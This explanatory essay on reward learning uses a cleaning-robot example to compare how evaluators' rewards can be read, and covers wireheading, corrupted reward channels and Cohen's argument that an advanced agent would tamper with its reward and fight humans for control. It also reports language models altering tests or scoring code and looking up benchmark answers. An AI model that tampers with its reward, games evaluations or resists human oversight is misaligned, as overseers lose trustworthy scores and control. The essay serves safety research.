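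Suppose that in the living room, dust on the open floor is worth 0, dust in a neat pile by the door is worth 5, and dust in the bin is worth 10. The owner sees everything and enters, as the reward, how much better or worse the room is than the evening before, which is a simple form of praise for improvement. Before the first evening, the dust was always on the floor. A robot that uses the bin from the first evening gets 10 that evening and 0 every evening after. A robot that leaves the dust on the floor until the last evening and then uses the bin gets 0 every evening until the last, when it gets 10.

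If the agent adds up the rewards, both plans are worth 10, so it doesn't care whether the room is clean for a month or for one evening. The agent in the post would prefer to leave the room dusty until the last evening, because it would take the final reward as the utility of the whole month. A month of cleanliness would then be worth 0, and a month of dust followed by one clean evening would be worth 10.

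A robot that knew what the owner was comparing could avoid both mistakes. If the rewards on four evenings were 5, 5, 0 and −5, it could keep a running total and find that the room was worth 5, 10, 10 and 5 more than at the start. The rewards still contain the information about utility, but the robot has to know about the owner's habit to recover it. In the general model, advantages also leave the harmless ambiguity of potential shaping unresolved, because shaping changes Q and V by the same amount in each state.

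### Judging moves against the best ones

People may also use a different standard, the best the agent could have done. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied this using comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, called segments, instead of entered rewards. Most systems that learn from comparisons assume that people prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues propose that people prefer the segment with less regret, where

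regret = V\*(start) − (sum of rewards + V\*(end)).

V\* is the best expected return available from a state. When actions have deterministic outcomes, a segment's regret is how much it reduced the best achievable return, so regret is 0 if every action was optimal.

For example, suppose a van is five steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1. If the van takes two steps towards the destination, the rewards sum to −2 and three steps remain, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it takes two steps away, the rewards also sum to −2 but seven steps remain, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. People who compared sums would be indifferent between the two segments. If they compared regrets instead, the choice formula with β = 1 predicts that they would pick the segment towards the destination 98% of the time.

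Knox and colleagues tested the idea on a ten-by-ten map. A van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and gained or lost small amounts for road surfaces, coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these values as sums of money, practised driving, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

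They measured how well each model predicted preferences they hadn't used to fit it. The average loss, which is lower for better predictions, was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for the choices people actually made. Regret is clearly the better model here, but neither predicts individual choices well. They also found that among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer segments that left the van in a better position.

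When the researchers trained on small batches of preferences, assuming regret led to near-optimal driving more often than assuming summed reward. With about 180 preferences or more, both assumptions always led to near-optimal driving, although regret usually did slightly better. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without those pairs that model led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

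Comparisons based on regret can also identify the best policy when comparisons based on sums can't. Suppose the van's only reward is -1 for each step, and the trip ends at the destination. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the sums for any two segments of equal length still differ by the same amount, so people who compared sums would make the same choices. But the reward for each step is now 1, so the best policy is to never arrive. Regret would change, because moves towards the destination would become mistakes.

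Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret reveal which actions are optimal, even if people never choose the segment with more regret by accident. Segments without a mistake have zero regret, so they rank above all the others, and their actions are exactly the optimal ones. The proof assumes that people can recognise mistakes, but an evaluator who doesn't know about a short cut won't recognise that a van made a mistake by missing it.

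Suppose an evaluator applied this standard when entering rewards, giving 0 for an optimal step and a negative number for a mistake. An agent that treated these numbers as the true rewards would still choose well in the same environment, because an optimal route would total 0 and any other route would total less. When actions have deterministic outcomes, these numbers equal the true rewards after potential-based shaping with V\* as the potential.

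These rewards would mislead the agent if the environment changed. Suppose the van is again five steps from its destination, and each step away adds 2 to the regret. A new road then opens that starts two steps behind the van and reaches the destination in one more step. The new route takes three steps instead of five, but the agent has learned that two steps back are worth −4 and five steps forward are worth 0, so it keeps to the old route.

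### Praising improvement or valuing it

MacGlashan and colleagues found that people praised a mediocre step from a dog that had been performing badly. Under the regret model, no mediocre step deserves a positive rating, whatever the learner did before. But MacGlashan's participants trained a dog whose past behaviour they knew, while those in the regret study compared segments from a van with no history. The same person might praise improvement in the first task and look for mistakes in the second.

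The agent in the post couldn't work out which of these habits its evaluator had. It considers utility functions over whole sequences of states, so one of them fits the rewards from an owner who values cleanliness every evening but praises only improvement. That function gives the highest utility to rooms that have just become cleaner, and an owner who really had those tastes would enter the same rewards. Similarly, an evaluator who enters 0 for a fall to get the agent across the bridge gives the same rewards as one who doesn't mind falls.

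A prior that favours utilities depending only on the present state would help with the owner who praises improvement, if the agent also considered that rewards might be comparisons. It wouldn't help with the bridge, because "falls are harmless" is just as simple as "falls are bad".

The designers can also change what they ask evaluators to do. Knox and colleagues suspect that training and the interface can influence whether people judge the quality of a decision or how it turned out. The experiments with dogs are weak evidence about evaluators given different instructions, because both groups of researchers asked people to train the dog, not to rate how good each situation was.

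## Could the rewards be about the reward signal itself?

An evaluator who praises improvement, or who pretends that a fall does no harm, still gives rewards that depend on what happens in the world. But every reward an agent has ever received also fits a stranger hypothesis, that the reward number itself matters rather than the state of the world it represents.

Suppose the cleaning robot's owner rates the living room on a phone, which sends the number to the robot. So far, the robot has always received the number the owner entered. Its goal could therefore be a clean room or receiving a 1. These goals conflict only when the two numbers differ, for instance if the robot leaves dust on the floor and sends itself a 1.

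Altering one's own reward is often called wireheading. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, traces the idea to a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner, in which a rat could push a bar to send current into the reward center of its brain. In 2011, Ring and Orseau showed that reward-maximising agents would use a "delusion box" that raised the reward they observed. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, extend the worry to agents that must learn their goal.

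### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

Their main example assumes away every problem with the evaluator's judgment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent doesn't know how the world works, so it has to learn what its rewards depend on.

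Two hypotheses fit all its past rewards. Cohen calls them the distal (far) and proximal (near) models in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The reward equals the number on the box under the distal model, and the number the camera sees under the proximal model.

The agent can test the two models by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4 and the paper has 1 written on it, the agent receives a reward of 1. The distal model predicted 0.4, so the agent rejects it and starts to maximise the number the camera records. The test could not have favoured the distal model, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera.

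People would take the paper away if they could, so an agent that plans far ahead has a reason to stop them. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would never finish securing the camera. It could always use more energy to reduce the remaining risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans, so it would compete with people for all the available energy.

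The test is decisive only for an agent that assumes the reward it receives is always correct. An agent that allows for errors could keep the distal model and conclude that the paper gave it a false reading. Both models would then fit the evidence, and the agent would have to choose between them using its prior. Suppose the robot can earn 0.9 per evening by cleaning, whichever hypothesis is true. Sending itself a 1 is worth 1 if the signal matters and 0 if the room matters. The robot therefore cleans unless it gives the signal hypothesis a probability above 0.9. If cleaning could earn only 0.3, the robot would tamper at any probability above 0.3.

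### Six assumptions

Cohen sets out six assumptions in the interview:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes understanding the value of information.
3. It doesn't consider the proximal model far less plausible than the distal one from the start.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
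5. If it has enough kinds of action available, some course of action would probably give it lasting control of its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four lead the agent to adopt the proximal model, and the last two make this dangerous.

Cohen says some of these can fail, and he has designed an agent that violates the second. The third probably fails for a program that only plays chess, since "I am rewarded for winning" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that simulates chess games. But a robot that already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers can add the proximal model with little extra complexity.

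Whether the fourth assumption holds depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose a robot that maximises the rewards it receives earns 0.9 per evening by cleaning. It could test what its rewards are by spending one evening sending itself a 1 instead. If its rewards are the numbers the owner enters, it loses 0.9 that evening. If they are the numbers that arrive (the proximal model), it gains 0.1 that evening and every evening after. At even odds, the test is worthwhile if the robot plans for more than 9 evenings. At odds of 1,000 to 1 against the proximal model, it must plan for more than 9,000 evenings, or about 25 years. However, a clever robot could wait for an evening when it had failed to clear the floor and expected a 0 anyway. It would then lose nothing by testing, so even a very sceptical robot would have a reason to try.

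The interviewer also questioned whether an agent could take over the world, since large groups of people have tried and failed. Cohen agreed that it is hard, and his argument covers only agents much more capable than people.

The most fundamental objection is that training with rewards may not produce an agent that wants reward. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without getting reward. The interviewer illustrated the objection with dog breeding. If someone bred from the dog in each litter that performed a task best, the later dogs would be good at the task without knowing about the selection or wanting to be selected.

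Cohen replied that some tasks require an agent to work out its goal as it goes. For example, an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, has to use the score to find out what counts as success. He also doubts that an agent that isn't trying to collect reward could collect far more of it than any person.

This reply shows that a capable agent must learn from the score, but not that it must value the score. A person who learns a game by watching the score may not want to edit it. However, Turner's essay now limits its claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behavior directly without using a model of the world. So it doesn't rule out Cohen's conclusion for agents that plan with a learned model.

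Designers could try to teach the agent the distinction by covering the camera during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as wrong. Cohen points out that a slightly longer proximal model would still fit, in which the reward is the number the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. He thinks designers might be able to make the proximal model so complicated this way that the agent ignores it, but he leaves the question open.

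### An agent that trusts the signal

The agent in *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* cannot adopt the proximal model, in which the reward is whatever number arrives. The agent is certain that it receives sampled rewards, so it gives the proximal model a prior probability of 0, and Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability from 0. In the agent's model, rewards come directly from the evaluator, so the agent can affect them only by affecting what the evaluator sees.

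The evaluator could still care about a number in the world. Suppose a meter on the living room wall shows 1 when the room is clean, and the agent isn't sure whether the owner values the clean room or the meter reading. The agent could test this by covering the meter with a sheet of paper that says 1 while the room is dusty. If the owner sees this and values cleanliness, they enter 0. The test now correctly supports the conclusion that the owner values the clean room, because the owner judges the result.

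This works only if the owner's number reaches the robot unaltered. Suppose the paper instead covers the screen on which the robot reads the owner's ratings. The owner enters 0 for the dusty room, the robot reads 1, and it concludes that the owner likes dusty rooms.

A few corrupted rewards can do lasting damage. The post's model assumes that an evaluator who sees everything makes no mistakes, so a single false reward of 1 for dust under the sofa makes the robot permanently rule out "clean". A robot that allows for typing errors never rules "clean" out completely, but a few false 1s are enough to make it start pushing dust under the sofa.

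The agent wouldn't try to alter the signal, since it believes this is impossible. But for the same reason, it wouldn't take care to protect the signal. If unplugging the receiver made cleaning easier, the robot would see no reason not to do it.

### Corrupted rewards

Designers could avoid this blind trust by giving the agent hypotheses in which the signal is sometimes wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study what such an agent could learn. In their model, the agent sees the state but may see the wrong reward. Each state *s* has a true reward, R_true(*s*), which plays the role of utility here. A corruption function C determines what the agent observes:

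R_obs(*s*) = C(*s*, R_true(*s*)).

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. If standing in the shower short-circuits a robot's reward sensor, the corruption function C might return 1 in that state, whatever the true reward is. In states without corruption, C leaves the reward unchanged. The agent's loss is how much less true reward it gets than a policy chosen with full knowledge from the start.

Their first result is a "no free lunch" theorem, which sets the same limit that Armstrong and Mindermann cite for people with flawed reasoning. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case loss is at least half the largest possible loss. The proof pairs any world with one where the true rewards are reversed, so that 0.2 becomes 0.8, but the corruption is changed to keep the observed rewards the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it acts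 identically in both. If it gets a true total of G over *t* steps in the first world, it gets *t* − G in the reversed one.

Let *M* be the highest total that any policy could get in the first world and *m* the lowest. The highest possible total in the reversed world is then *t* − *m*. The agent loses *M* − *G* in the first world and (*t* − *m*) − (*t* − *G*) = *G* − *m* in the reversed one. These losses add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one of them is (*M* − *m*)/2 or more. Choosing the world where *M* − *m* is largest gives the theorem.

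Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that treats rewards only as evidence isn't guaranteed to do well, even if corruption is limited, the agent can move freely between states, and many of the states are good. Suppose ten states show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two are corrupt. After exploring, the agent settles in the state it considers best, say the one that shows 1. The same observations fit a world in which that state is really worth 0.1 and the state showing 0.1 is really worth 1. In that world, the agent gets 0.9 less than it could at every step after it settles.

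This is a worst-case result. If such swaps are rare and the agent's prior reflects that, the agent will usually do well. But treating rewards as evidence doesn't by itself protect an agent from a state whose rewards overstate its value, because the agent learns about each state only while in that state.

### Ratings from somewhere else

Everitt and colleagues' solution is decoupled feedback, which lets an agent in one state learn about the value of another. This feedback could come from stories, a supervisor's actions, or occasional careful evaluations by a person. In their model, an agent in state *s* receives a rating of a randomly chosen state *s*′, or a blank if *s* provides no information about *s*′.

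Here is a three-state example that isn't from the paper. The dust can be in the bin, under the sofa or on the open floor. A "clean" owner sees everything and enters ratings without errors, and the robot knows that each place is worth either 0 or 1. The robot's receiver is under the sofa, and dust there jams it so that every rating arrives as a 1. The robot knows that at most one of the three states corrupts ratings, but not which one.

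With ordinary rewards, the robot gets 1 for the bin, 1 for the sofa and 0 for the floor. Four utility functions fit:

- the bin and the sofa are good, and no state is corrupt;
- only the sofa is good, and the bin state is corrupt;
- only the bin is good, and the sofa state is corrupt;
- all three places are good, and the floor state is corrupt.

If these are equally likely, the bin and the sofa are each worth 0.75 on average, and the floor is worth 0.25. Pushing is worth 0.75. Binning still leaves dust on the floor one evening in ten, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. The robot therefore pushes, and receives another reward of 1 every evening.

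Suppose the owner also rates photographs of the room with the dust in each of the three places. The table shows the ratings that reach the robot.

| Where the dust is when the rating arrives | Rating of the bin | Rating of the sofa | Rating of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the bin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Under the sofa | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| On the open floor | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first and third rows agree. Any utility function other than "only the bin is good" would make both corrupt, which the robot knows is impossible. The robot therefore learns the owner's utilities and that the sofa state is the corrupt one.

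Everitt and colleagues prove that if at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward when it can observe each state from more than 2*q* states, or from at least one state known to be safe. With more than 2*q* ratings, the majority must be right. Under either condition, their evidence-based agent's average loss per step tends to zero. In the living room, *q* is 1, so three states are enough. If no ratings arrived while dust was on the floor, the robot would have only the first two rows. It could trust the first row only if it already knew that dust in the bin didn't affect the receiver.

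The majority vote works because the jammed receiver's effect on a rating depends on where the dust is when the rating arrives, not on which place the owner is rating. An owner who wrongly believed that hidden dust was harmless would rate the sofa 1 in every row, and the majority would be wrong. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover a robot that permanently breaks its receiver.

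The photographs alone also don't rule out the hypothesis that only the number the robot receives matters. Under that hypothesis, dust under the sofa really is worth 1, because it makes the robot receive a 1, and the ratings of 0 from the other two states are wrong. The robot rejects this hypothesis only because it assumes that at most one state is corrupt.

### What trained systems have done

In late 2025, NIST, the US government's standards institute, described several cases of language models cheating on evaluations. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, saw models change the tests or scoring code to get a higher score. Scale AI, another evaluator, caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks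 and found that some leading models cheated in most cases. More capable models generally cheated more.

These findings are good evidence that models alter or game scores, but much weaker evidence about which hypothesis a model holds. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, and doesn't try to judge what the models understood. Looking up an answer doesn't interfere with the scoring. Changing the tests is closer to holding paper in front of the camera, but it has at least three possible explanations. The model may be pursuing the reward signal, it may have learned that its task is to make the tests pass, or it may be repeating a habit that training happened to reinforce.

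The impossible benchmarks can't distinguish these explanations because they offer no honest way to complete the task. Under Turner's definition, researchers would have to test whether a model reliably chose a broken program with a good score over a working program with a bad score. Even then, a model whose only goal was making the tests pass might choose the same way as one whose goal was reward. Researchers would need a case where the model could make the tests pass but correctly predicted that no reward would follow.
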